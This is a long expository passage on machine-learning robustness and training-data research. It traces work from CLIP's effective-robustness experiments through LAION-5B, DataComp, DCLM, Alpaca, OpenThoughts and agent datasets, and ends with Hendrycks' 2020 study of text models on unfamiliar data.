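They ruled out dataset size immediately because Taori's team had found that shrinking the training set didn't change effective robustness. It was harder to separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures, because CLIP's training data differed from ImageNet in both. The team therefore built one dataset that adds captions to ImageNet pictures and another that strips captions from web pictures.

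The ImageNet-Captions dataset pairs ImageNet photographs with their original text from Flickr. Most ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, where the uploader's title, description and tags are often still online. Researchers started from a 2011 list of 14,197,122 image addresses and kept the Flickr addresses in the 1,000 standard classes, which left 642,147. They then dropped images that were missing from the standard training set or had profanity in their text. This left 463,622 images, each with a class label and its original text. The text includes the class name in 94% of cases.

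The team trained one ResNet-50 on these pictures with captions, as CLIP was trained, and another with labels, as an ordinary classifier. The two had roughly the same effective robustness, far less than OpenAI's CLIP, which suggests that captions alone don't make models robust. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

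The second experiment removed language from training. It used the Flickr pictures in YFCC-15M because CLIP models trained on that dataset show effective robustness. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the pictures alone using SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1,694,125 pictures whose captions named exactly one class, and discarded the captions. They fine-tuned the network on the resulting dataset, YFCC-Classification. The fine-tuned network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted data, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions.

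In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues arrange the experiments in a two-by-two grid, which comes out like this:

| | Trained with labels | Trained with captions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | Little or no effective robustness | Little or no effective robustness |
| YFCC pictures | Effective robustness | Effective robustness |

Effective robustness changed when the training images changed, but not when captions were added or removed. Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred combinations of prompts on a trained CLIP model. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Three contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness. The researchers concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that captions had helped only indirectly,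 by making a huge, varied dataset easy to assemble.

These experiments were far smaller than CLIP's, and the captioned ImageNet model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so captions might still help in ways that only appear with more data. In 2022, Shibani Santurkar, one of the MIT researchers who corrected ImageNetV2, and colleagues found that captions improve transfer to new tasks if the dataset is large and the captions are descriptive and consistent. But this kind of transfer involves further training, so it is not the same as robustness to a shift.

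A more serious gap is that Fang and colleagues never measured diversity. They compared ImageNet with YFCC, which differ in many respects, and "more diverse" is their description of the difference. There is good evidence that the pictures mattered more than the captions, but much less that diversity was what mattered about them. If it were, mixing several sources should have helped, but it didn't.

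### Six sources of pictures

The group next tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco et al., 2022), where they trained CLIP models on six public data sources and evaluated them on four natural distribution shifts.

| Source | Pairs | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC (Flickr) | 15 million | None of the four |
| LAION (web pages) | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions (web pages) | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
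| RedCaps (the discussion site Reddit) | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock (stock photographs and art) | 15 million | ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| Wikipedia | 5 million | None of the four |

On ImageNetV2, models trained on any of the six sources fell on the same line. On the other shifts, the sources differed widely, and none was best on all of them. Careful editing did not guarantee robustness, since Wikipedia did no better than sources with minimal filtering. Some of the differences seem to arise because models do better on kinds of images they saw in training. The Shutterstock models, for example, did best on sketches, and a stock-image library sells many drawings.

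Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on an even mix of YFCC and LAION, keeping the total at 15 million pairs. The mixture's line fell between the lines of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs didn't change this, and varying the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's. So a model trained on both sources had less effective robustness than one trained on the better source alone.

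They explain this with a simplified model of two classes, in which a dataset is a cloud of points around a direction θ that separates the classes. With enough data and dimensions, a model's accuracies on two tests satisfy:

Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = k · ρ₁ · cos(θ₁, θ)

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = k · ρ₂ · cos(θ₂, θ)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches accuracy much as the logit does. θ is the separating direction in the training data, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the corresponding directions in the two tests. ρ₁ and ρ₂ describe how clear the signal is in each test. The factor k covers the number of training examples, how noisy they are and how good the training method is. Dividing the second equation by the first gives the slope of the line:

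slope = ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) ÷ (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ))

Because k cancels, more data of the same kind or a better algorithm only moves a model along its line. Changing the line's slope requires a different direction θ, and therefore a different kind of data.

Suppose the two tests are equally clear. A training set with a cosine of 0.9 with ImageNet and 0.45 with sketches has a slope of 0.5, and one with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 has a slope of 0.75. Mixing the two sets makes θ a weighted average of their directions, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the slope then falls between 0.5 and 0.75.

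The result is about the slope, and a mixture can still be more accurate than a single source. In later tests with a fixed amount of training, the group combined three of these sources and reached 37.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 27.0% for the best single source. But the slope result counts against the idea that more variety means more robustness. Nguyen and colleagues advised dataset builders to test each source separately on several shifts, then take more data from the better ones.

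### LAION-5B

Meanwhile, Schmidt's group was helping to build a much larger public dataset. LAION, a German non-profit network of volunteers, set out to make an open replacement for OpenAI's unreleased data. It released LAION-400M in 2021 and LAION-5B, with more than five billion pairs, in 2022. Schmidt's biography for a 2023 talk lists LAION-5B and OpenCLIP, open-source code for training CLIP models, among his group's contributions.

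The LAION recipe has three main steps:

1. Extract images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, together with their alt text, the description that a page gives for people who cannot see the image. LAION-5B began with about 50 billion images.
2. Run each image and its text through one of OpenAI's CLIP models and compute their similarity.
3. Discard pairs below a cut-off. This was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B.

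About one pair in ten passes the filter. The similarity score is good at catching useless captions, such as "IMG_2187.jpg" on a picture of a bicycle, but using it means that a closed model helped choose the open data. In the simplified setting that Nguyen and colleagues use, filtering with a more robust model makes the resulting data better, but a model trained on that data cannot have a better slope than the filtering model.

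LAION's data did not work quite as well as OpenAI's. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) includes scores for two models of the same size (ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer), one from OpenAI and one trained by the OpenCLIP project on LAION-400M. Both scored 59.6% on sketches, but OpenAI's led by 2.7 points on ImageNet, 9.0 on ObjectNet (68.9% against 59.9%) and 24.3 on ImageNet-A. Both datasets have about 400 million pairs from the web, so the large gaps on some shifts again suggest that the choice of pictures matters.

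*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), by Mehdi Cherti, Schmidt and others, compared how fast errors fall with more computation when models are trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION's. It fits the curve E = βCᵅ, where E is the error rate and C the computation. On the robustness datasets, α was −0.24 for OpenAI's data and −0.13 for LAION's, so using ten times more computation would cut the error by about 42% with OpenAI's data but only 26% with LAION's. The gap was smaller on ImageNet itself (31% with OpenAI's data and 22% with LAION's). The OpenAI curve was fitted to only three models, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

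The main criticism of LAION-5B concerned illegal content. Nobody can check billions of pictures by hand. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and others had already found pornography and racial slurs in LAION-400M. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

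LAION took its datasets offline, saying it had zero tolerance for illegal content. It pointed out that it distributes links and captions, not pictures. It compared its data with child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse material, removed 2,236 links, and released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION's *OpenCLIP DataComp* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face links to the new dataset's two editions, "research" and "research-safe".

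This addressed the specific finding, but checking against lists of known material cannot find images that nobody has reported. LAION also could not recall the copies people had already downloaded or change models already trained on its data, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, which used LAION-2B.

### DataComp: a contest over data

Ilharco (2023) wrote in *Announcing DataComp*, a post on LAION's website, that the team had always seen LAION-5B as "only the first step". Alex Dimakis, a co-author at the University of Texas at Austin, called DataComp "LAION 2.0" in his slides. The 34 authors also included Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar, who had worked together on ImageNetV2. The authors thanked Alec Radford for his early encouragement.

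In most machine-learning contests, everyone gets the same data and competes to build the best model. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, reversed this. Participants cannot change the model, the training code or the amount of computation, and compete only on the data. An entry goes through four steps:

1. Choose one of four scales. The smallest takes less than ten hours on one graphics processor, and the largest about 40,000 processor-hours, as much as OpenAI's largest CLIP models.
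2. Choose the training data, either by filtering a shared pool or, in a separate track, by bringing in outside sources.
3. Train a CLIP model with the fixed code.
4. Test it zero-shot on 38 tasks.

The rules fix the number of examples processed in training, 12.8 billion at the largest scale, but not the size of the dataset. Someone who keeps 6.4 billion pairs therefore makes two passes over them, and someone who keeps 3.2 billion makes four. A model trained on a small dataset gets as much training as one trained on a large dataset, so whoever selects the data must decide whether new but poor examples help more than repeats of good ones.

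The pool, CommonPool, also comes from Common Crawl. The organisers found about 88 billion image links with text, tried to download 40 billion of the images and succeeded with 16.8 billion. The download software also blurs faces. Automatic filters removed about 19% as explicit or otherwise unsafe, which left 13.6 billion. The organisers then removed near-copies of the test pictures and drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the remaining 13.1 billion. Removing near-copies addresses the simplest kind of leak from test to training data but leaves in other sketches and renditions of the same objects.

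Gadre and colleagues ran more than 300 baseline experiments. Gadre, in *DataComp*, his slides on the project, describes the procedure: they tried many filters at the two smaller scales, moved the best ones up to the third, and ran the winners at the largest. The best dataset, DataComp-1B, came from these baselines and not from an outside entrant. It keeps only pairs that pass two filters:

- The caption must fit the picture. The pair has to be in the top 30% of the pool by CLIP similarity.
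- The picture must resemble something in ImageNet. The team sorted the pool's pictures into 100,000 clusters using CLIP's image vectors, and kept the clusters closest to at least one ImageNet training picture.

The results below are for the same ViT-L/14 model with the same amount of training.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | Average of six ImageNet shifts | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
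| Whole pool | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| Pool with LAION-2B's filter | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.7% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP similarity | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| DataComp-1B (both filters) | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| OpenAI's private data | 0.4 billion | 75.5% | 64.9% | 61.7% |

A model trained on DataComp-1B scored 6.9 points higher on ImageNet than one trained on the whole pool, using about a ninth of the pairs, and 3.7 points higher than one trained on OpenAI's data. A 400-million-pair selection from the pool, the same size as OpenAI's set, also gave a better result than OpenAI's data (76.3%), so dataset size does not explain the improvement over OpenAI. The DataComp-1B model also beat a larger model trained on LAION-2B (78.5%) that had needed nine times as much computation.

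The choice of images mattered more than the number. At the second-largest scale, training on a random tenth of the pool gave 42.6% accuracy on ImageNet, not far below the 45.9% from the whole pool, while training on the top 30% by CLIP similarity gave 57.8%. But the best filter depended on scale. At the smallest scale, the combination of filters behind DataComp-1B did worse than CLIP similarity alone (3.9% against 5.1%).

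Some reasonable-sounding ideas failed badly. For example, when the team tried balancing the types of object in the data, so that rare ones appeared as often as common ones, ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.6% to 3.8%. The team suspected training broke down because the same few pictures of rare objects came up too often.

Gadre shows that adding four outside collections to the best filtered set raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.1% to 65.6% at the second-largest scale but made no difference at the largest.

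### The old tests as a scoreboard

Six of the 38 tasks are the natural shifts in the table: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C, which has synthetic shifts, is not included. The other tasks include classifying satellite pictures, recognizing traffic signs and finding the right caption for a photograph. Robustness tests were therefore still used, but as one part of a general score for dataset quality.

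DataComp-1B also improved on OpenAI's data on these six tests, but it's less clear that it produced a more robust model in the older sense. ImageNet accuracy rose by 3.7 points and average accuracy under distribution shift by 3.0, so the gap between them did not shrink. Gadre and colleagues report that models trained on their filtered datasets all follow a common trend, above the line for models trained on ImageNet. Better filtering mostly moved models up that trend.

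The second filter also favours ImageNet by design. At the second-largest scale, where the team tried the filters separately, choosing pictures that resemble ImageNet's gave a higher score on ImageNet than choosing captions that mention objects from a longer ImageNet list (57.2% against 56.1%), but a lower score on the shifts (45.4% against 46.5%). The 79.2% therefore slightly overstates how good DataComp-1B is, though its lead on the shifts and on the full set of tasks shows that the gain was not just a closer match to ImageNet.

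Crabbé and colleagues compared the same two models on five of the shifts, including ObjectNet. The model trained on DataComp-1B averaged 76%, and the one trained on OpenAI's data averaged 72%. After being fine-tuned on ImageNet, both scored 85% on it, but the DataComp model still led on the shifts, 71% to 67%. The ImageNet score alone would therefore not have shown the advantage of better pretraining data.

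On ObjectNet, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores 68.9%, while a larger model trained on DataComp-1B in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* scores 74.1%. Part of that difference comes from the model's size. The paper also reports results for the larger model trained the same way on LAION-2B, which allows a fairer comparison of the data. Switching from LAION-2B to DataComp-1B raised accuracy from 77.9% to 81.5% on ImageNet and from 71.1% to 74.1% on ObjectNet. The biggest gain was 10.7 points, on ImageNet-A.

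Some of the 38 tasks show the limits of filtering web data. Camelyon17 tests whether a model can recognise cancer in tissue slides from a hospital whose slides it was not trained on. Every model that Gadre and colleagues tested scored close to chance, whatever the filter. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from homes at different income levels. Models with higher average accuracy had a larger gap between that average and their accuracy on pictures from poorer homes.

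### Schmidt's reasons

Schmidt has described this change of direction in talks. In *Empirical science of ML*, a set of slides covering 2019 to 2022, he divides machine learning into algorithms and data. He lists training procedures, architectures and loss functions under algorithms, with "thousands of papers", and puts a question mark under data. He adds that researchers usually hold the data fixed and improve the model.

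Schmidt is more direct in the abstract of a February 2023 talk, which the Japanese research centre RIKEN-AIP (2023) published. He writes that researchers have proposed many methods for making networks reliable under distribution shift, yet there is still much room for improvement. He asks, "Are better training algorithms or training data the more promising way forward?" His evidence follows the order of his own work: the comparison of more than 200 models, in which CLIP stood out; the weight-averaging methods that preserve CLIP's robustness; the experiments that traced that robustness to the data; and LAION-5B.

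The reason he gives is scientific: the gains had come from data. He presents datasets as a way to continue the work on robustness, not as a new subject. Fang and colleagues had ended their paper similarly, calling dataset design a "sometimes overlooked area" and hoping that others would put more effort into it.

In the DataComp paper, Gadre and colleagues cite the finding that public datasets scaled worse than private ones as evidence that the field needed better methods for designing data. Falling short of OpenAI with LAION's data probably also pushed the group towards a systematic contest, but Schmidt doesn't say so in the abstract.

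By 2024, Schmidt had added DataComp to the title of his talk *A data-centric view on reliable generalization*. In winter 2026, he taught Stanford's *CS525*, a course on training data for AI. It opened with ImageNet, and the second lecture was on "reliable generalization from training data".

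## From image data to training data for language models

In June 2024 the DataComp team moved its contest from images to text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the new contest, DCLM. Participants could still change only the data, but the data was now used to train a language model, which learns to predict the next word. The paper's three senior authors, Ludwig Schmidt, Vaishaal Shankar and Achal Dave, had all worked on the 2020 effective-robustness study. The 59 authors also included Gabriel Ilharco, Mitchell Wortsman, Samir Gadre and Thao Nguyen, who had worked on the image datasets.

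The team complained that papers on text data usually compared models that differed in design or amount of training as well as in data, so nobody could tell how much the data had contributed. It also complained that companies that published model weights, such as Meta with its Llama models, said very little about the models' training data.

### DCLM step by step

DCLM starts from 200 billion documents that Common Crawl collected before 2023. They contain 240 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A participant picks one of five scales, each with a set number of model parameters, N (the adjustable numbers in the network), and a set number of training tokens, D:

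D = 20 · N · m

computation ≈ 6 · N · D

Each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, multiplied by m, which is 1 or 2. Twenty is close to the ratio that earlier research had found most efficient. The smallest scale trains a model with 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, which takes 26 hours on one H100 graphics processor. The largest trains a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens, which takes 7,300 hours.

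Small experiments are useful only if they predict the results of large ones. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data and found that scores at the smallest scale had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 6.9 billion parameters. For scores at 2.8 billion parameters, the correlation with those at 6.9 billion was 0.98.

The finished model takes 53 tests. One of the main scores is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects that Dan Hendrycks and others had built. Another is "Core", an average over 22 tasks that give steady results even for small models. Guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no task but only 25% on one with four options, so Core rescales each accuracy a by the accuracy r of random guessing:

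centred accuracy = (a − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A model that gets 70% on a four-option task therefore scores 0.6, or 60 on the 100-point scale used below.

Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments of their own to find a good recipe, and called the resulting dataset DCLM-Baseline. The recipe has four steps:

1. Extract the text from each web page. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but extracting the text afresh with a better tool raised Core from 20.7 to 24.1 in models with 1.4 billion parameters.
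2. Drop pages that fail simple rules, for example rules against spam. The team took these from RefinedWeb, the best of four existing public datasets it tested.
3. Remove repeated text. A program keeps a compact record of every run of 13 tokens it has met, and deletes a paragraph if more than 80% of its runs have appeared before.
4. Score each remaining document with a small classifier and keep the top 10%.

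This leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

Small decisions in this data recipe can have large effects. When the team counted runs as short as five tokens as repeats, and also split the data differently, MMLU accuracy at the largest scale was 32.5% instead of 44.3%, while Core hardly changed. Cooking pages often contain lines like "1 stick of butter", and deleting them as repeats damages the page.

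Li and colleagues regard the learned filter in step 4 as the key to the dataset. They compared several kinds, again with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Quality filter | Core |
|---|---|
| None (steps 1 to 3 only) | 27.5 |
| Keep pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Ask a language model whether the document is useful | 28.6 |
| Keep text that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
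| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The winning method, fastText, is also one of the simplest. It looks only at which words and pairs of neighbouring words a document contains. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of good text. The choice of good text made a big difference. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored 35.7 on Core when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were a mixture of instructions with answers and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

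DataComp-1B had kept pictures that resembled ImageNet's, and something similar may have happened here, since questions with answers look more like an exam than most web pages do. Copied exam questions do not seem to explain the result, though. The team searched the data for MMLU questions, deleted the matches and retrained, and accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

Adding reputable sources did not help DCLM-Baseline either. When Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and forum answers together made up a third of the mixture, three weaker web datasets improved, but DCLM-Baseline's Core score fell by 1.2 points. Nguyen and colleagues had found much the same with images, where mixing a good source with a worse one diluted the good one.

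### The 64% result

The team's best model had 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens and scored 64% on MMLU. In 2024 this was the highest score for a model of that size with public training data, 6.6 points above the previous best, MAP-Neo. Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose training data is private, scored 66%. It has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by the formula above its training used (8 × 15) ÷ (7 × 2.6), or 6.6, times as much computation. The often-repeated "6.6 times less compute" refers only to this comparison. Alibaba's Qwen-2 7B, also trained on private data, scored 72%.

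The filter accounts for only part of the 64% score. The model scored about 52% after 2 trillion tokens and about 63% after a final phase in which the team lowered the learning rate, applied a stricter version of the filter and made 30% of the data mathematical text. The team also trained two models of the same size on 280 billion tokens each, which is a fairer test of the dataset. The one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8%, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered web dataset, scored 37.3%.

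The team ran the final training phase twice and averaged the weights of the two models into a "model soup", a method from robustness research. The separate models scored 62.7% and 63.4%, and the averaged model scored 63.9%.

### Filters that disagree with people

Li and colleagues also tested whether good filters agree with human readers. They asked 16 AI professors and graduate students to judge 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model. The instructions gave a noodle recipe as an example of a good document and the dial-in details of a prayer line as a bad one. Three annotators judged each document. Two annotators agreed 71% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 documents.

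The team then measured how well each filter matched the majority verdict, using the probability that the filter scores a random good document above a random bad one, which is 50% for guessing. The filter that prompts a language model to judge documents matched people best, at about 82%, but training on its selection gave a Core score of only about 28.5. Several fastText filters gave scores above 31, though they matched people less well. The fastText filters with the best and worst Core scores both matched people at about 73%, so agreement with people did not show which was better.

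In a guest lecture at Stanford in January 2026, Shankar presented it as surprising that filters which disagree with people can produce better models. The evidence supports that, but it does not show that disagreement is an advantage. On most tasks, there was no relationship between disagreement and model quality.

The annotation task also differed from filtering. Annotators had to mark down documents for personal information and vulgar language, which hardly affect a model's benchmark scores. They judged one document at a time, while a model trains on billions. An annotator might reasonably approve every clear, well-written recipe and end up with far too many. Li and colleagues similarly suspect that human selection produces too little variety, but they did not test this.

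### From Alpaca to OpenThoughts

A language model trained only on web text can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples. Rohan Taori, first author of the effective-robustness study, worked on such examples at Stanford. In The Sequence's interview *Rohan Taori on Stanford's Alpaca, Alpaca Farm and the Future of LLMs*, he described himself as a PhD student there, working to understand and improve how people use machine-learning systems in the real world.

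His best-known project after the move to Stanford, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), came out in March 2023, more than a year before DCLM. The team gave 175 human-written instructions with answers as examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which then generated 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on the generated examples took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

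In a blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. But the judges were the project's five student authors, and the test instructions came from Self-Instruct, the earlier project that had supplied the 175 examples, so a robustness researcher would call the test close to the training distribution. The team warned that the evaluation was limited and that Alpaca's answers often contained falsehoods, such as Dar es Salaam being the capital of Tanzania. It soon took down its public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

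The team said it did the work because academics could not study the failings of instruction-following models without a decent one to experiment on. It also asked what properties instruction data needs, a question it could not answer with Alpaca alone.

Schmidt's group studied a version of that question for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. When the OpenThoughts paper appeared in June 2025, Schmidt described the dataset on X as his group's third large open one, after DataComp and DCLM. Dave and Shankar were again co-authors.

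In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) collected questions, had a strong "teacher" model write out its reasoning and answers, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the results. They divided this process into six stages: finding sources of questions, mixing the sources, filtering the questions, removing duplicates and sampling several answers to each question, filtering the answers, and choosing the teacher. In each experiment, they varied one stage, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, covering 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science.

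Several results went against common practice:

- DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B on the target tests, but QwQ-32B was the better teacher.
- No method of filtering out bad answers gave a significant improvement. The project's own first dataset had discarded wrong answers.
- Questions from the one or two best sources worked better than a mixture of eight or sixteen.
- Sampling many answers to the same question, up to at least 16, was an effective way to enlarge the dataset.

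The final dataset has 1.2 million examples. The model trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% over 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on private data from R1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the two models scored 53% and 38%.

The team had kept four of the 12 tests, including AIME 2025, out of its experiments to measure generalization. OpenThinker3-7B beat the DeepSeek model by wide margins on three of them. On the fourth, the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it scored 10.2% to the DeepSeek model's 12.4%.

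### Training data for agents

OpenThoughts (2025) announced a successor for agents on December 5, 2025. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer, such as fixing a bug in a program, instead of only answering questions. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) published the full experiments in June 2026 in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, with Schmidt as one of two senior authors. They complain, as the DCLM team had, that companies reveal little about their data. The paper on DeepSeek's V4 model is more than 50 pages long but has only two paragraphs on the training data.

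The team ran more than 100 experiments with 10,000 examples each. It compared 95 sources of tasks, and the choice of source mattered more than any other choice. Depending on the source, the fine-tuned model solved between 0% and 32% of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The third-ranked source was a question-and-answer forum about Tezos, a blockchain. Rewriting the tasks to make them harder or clearer did not reliably improve results.

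Mixing data sources helped more than it had in OpenThoughts. Training on software-repair tasks alone gave the best SWE-Bench score but a poor score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. A mixture of the four best sources did well on both. In the largest runs, repeating the few best sources brought diminishing returns, so the team added more sources. Across the group's work on images, reasoning and agents, more varied data has not always been better. Whether it helps seems to depend on how good the additional sources are, how broad the tests are and how soon the best source runs out.

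The final 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 100,000 examples, averaged 44.8% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier model with open data, Nemotron-Terminal-32B, averaged 40.9%.

Schmidt's group also helped create Terminal-Bench. Schmidt (2026) calls it an industry standard in the abstract of his May 2026 talk, *Data for training and evaluating agents*. He had become known for a new test set for image classifiers, and he was now building tests again alongside training data.

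### Jobs at AI companies

Most people in this line of work have also taken jobs at companies. Schmidt was already a member of the technical staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when he gave an invited talk at an ICLR workshop in 2024. He was then on leave from the University of Washington and about to join Stanford. Stanford Data Science's *Meet New SDS Faculty Ludwig Schmidt at the Causal Science Center Conference* describes his Anthropic roles as past, but his biography for the May 2026 talk lists both Stanford and Anthropic as current.

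Two of his closest collaborators joined the same company. Wortsman's homepage listed him on Anthropic's pretraining team in September 2025. His 2024 dissertation was titled "Robust and reliable large-scale transfer learning", according to his page on dblp, an index of computer-science publications. Dave, who had worked on generative models and dataset quality at the Toyota Research Institute, listed Anthropic as his employer on his homepage in March 2026.

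Ilharco writes on his homepage that he joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 and Meta Superintelligence Labs in July 2025. Shankar was at Apple when DCLM appeared in June 2024. Its first two authors, Jeffrey Li and Alex Fang, were at both Apple and the University of Washington. The OpenThoughts paper, which appeared a year later, lists no affiliation for Shankar.

None of these biographies gives a reason for the move, but the cost of the experiments is a likely one. Li and colleagues write that limited computing power kept them from training models above 7 billion parameters or testing every idea at large scale. AI companies can do both, but they seldom publish the kind of data experiments that made this group known.

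### Is this still robustness research?

Schmidt seems to think his group is still studying what makes a model work on material it was not trained for, but now in the models that people currently use. In the outline of his Stanford course, *Training Data for AI* (Schmidt, 2026), he uses the first three lectures to argue from ImageNetV2, effective robustness and CLIP that data is the key to reliable generalization. He calls ImageNet a "model organism", a simple case in which to study something more general, and adds that similar patterns often appear in other datasets and learning problems. Later lectures cover LAION-5B, DCLM, Alpaca and OpenThoughts. Stanford's *Ludwig Schmidt* profile page still listed "reliable generalization" among his research interests in November 2026.

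The course slightly oversimplifies the history. Schmidt writes that earlier changes to architectures and training algorithms brought no meaningful robustness gains on the benchmarks where CLIP succeeded, but DeepAugment and AugMix did bring gains on one of them, ImageNet-R. CLIP's gains were much larger and covered more kinds of shift, so this exception only slightly weakens his main argument.

A more serious objection is that DCLM does not measure robustness. Its pool contains almost every kind of text, so no test differs from the training data in a known way, and its scores measure average general ability. Li and colleagues present the work as a way to train better models with less computation, and leave safety for later versions. For anyone who regards robustness as a safety problem, DCLM is a clear case of a capabilities externality, a side effect in which safety research makes models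 more capable in general.

Later work at Apple goes further in this direction. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, David Mizrahi and colleagues choose web text that resembles the benchmarks, which made training 2.1 times as efficient as with DCLM-Baseline. According to Josh Gardner's publication list, those colleagues include him and two other members of the DCLM team, Li and Fang. Recht, Schmidt and Shankar had built ImageNetV2 in 2019 to find out whether researchers had fitted their models to a test, whereas Mizrahi's team fits the data to the tests on purpose. The selected data matched or beat the alternatives even when the team aimed at one set of benchmarks and measured on another, so the method is not simply cheating. But like Radford, the team avoids the problem of unfamiliar data and no longer studies how models cope with it.

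The agent project comes closer to the old question. Raoof and colleagues kept five of their seven benchmarks out of the experiments and label them "OOD", for out-of-distribution. Averaging their published scores in two groups gives this:

| Model | Two benchmarks used in development | Five held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-Agent model | 40.1% | 46.7% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | 33.5% | 43.9% |

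The new model's lead shrinks from 6.6 points to 2.8, and it trails by about 15 points on MedAgentBench, a test of medical tasks. Some of the improvement therefore did not carry over to unfamiliar work. Another open model in the comparison matches Nemotron on the two development benchmarks, at 33.6%, but averages only 35.1% on the other five. Taori's team had designed effective robustness to measure such differences, which a single average over seven benchmarks does not show.

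## From ImageNet test sets to exams for language models

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors turned to language models well before Schmidt's group did, and they kept building tests. In their first large study of text, in April 2020, they asked how much accuracy a model loses on data from a different source, as they had in their image work.

### Text models on unfamiliar text

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu, Song and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 text models. Some were pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn from a large body of general text before being fine-tuned for a task. The rest were older designs, most of which started from ready-made word vectors (lists of numbers that represent single words) and learned everything else from the task's own examples.

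The team created natural distribution shifts from seven existing datasets in two ways. They split some by category, such as Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine. They paired others, such as SST-2 (short film reviews by critics) with IMDb (long film reviews by ordinary viewers). They then trained models on one part and tested them on both. The results below are for models trained on IMDb to judge whether a review is favourable.

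| Model | Accuracy on IMDb | Accuracy on SST-2 (shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (reads word by word), word2vec vectors | 89.9% | 63.7% |
| Convolutional network, word2vec vectors | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| BERT Base | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% |

BERT Base beats the convolutional network by less than one point on IMDb but by almost five points on the unfamiliar reviews in SST-2. Its higher ordinary accuracy therefore can't explain most of its lead on SST-2. Effective robustness, which Taori's team proposed for images the same year, is based on the same kind of comparison.

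The gap was widest on a task where models rate how similar two sentences are. When the sentences came from video captions instead of picture captions, the correlation between the LSTM's ratings and people's fell from 0.76 to 0.38, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.94. Some shifts were too mild to reveal much. A change of cuisine, for example, lowered the scores of most models, old or new, by only a few points. But RoBERTa's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.76 when the sentences came from another news collection instead of news headlines.

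The second half of the study asked whether a model's confidence drops on text unlike its training data, which would let a system flag that text for a person to check. The team set each film-review classifier's threshold so that it flagged 95% of such texts, then measured what share of ordinary reviews it also flagged. Random guessing would flag 95% of them. The LSTM with word2vec vectors flagged 92%, BERT Large 31% and RoBERTa 43%, so the model that coped best with unfamiliar reviews was not the best at flagging unfamiliar text.

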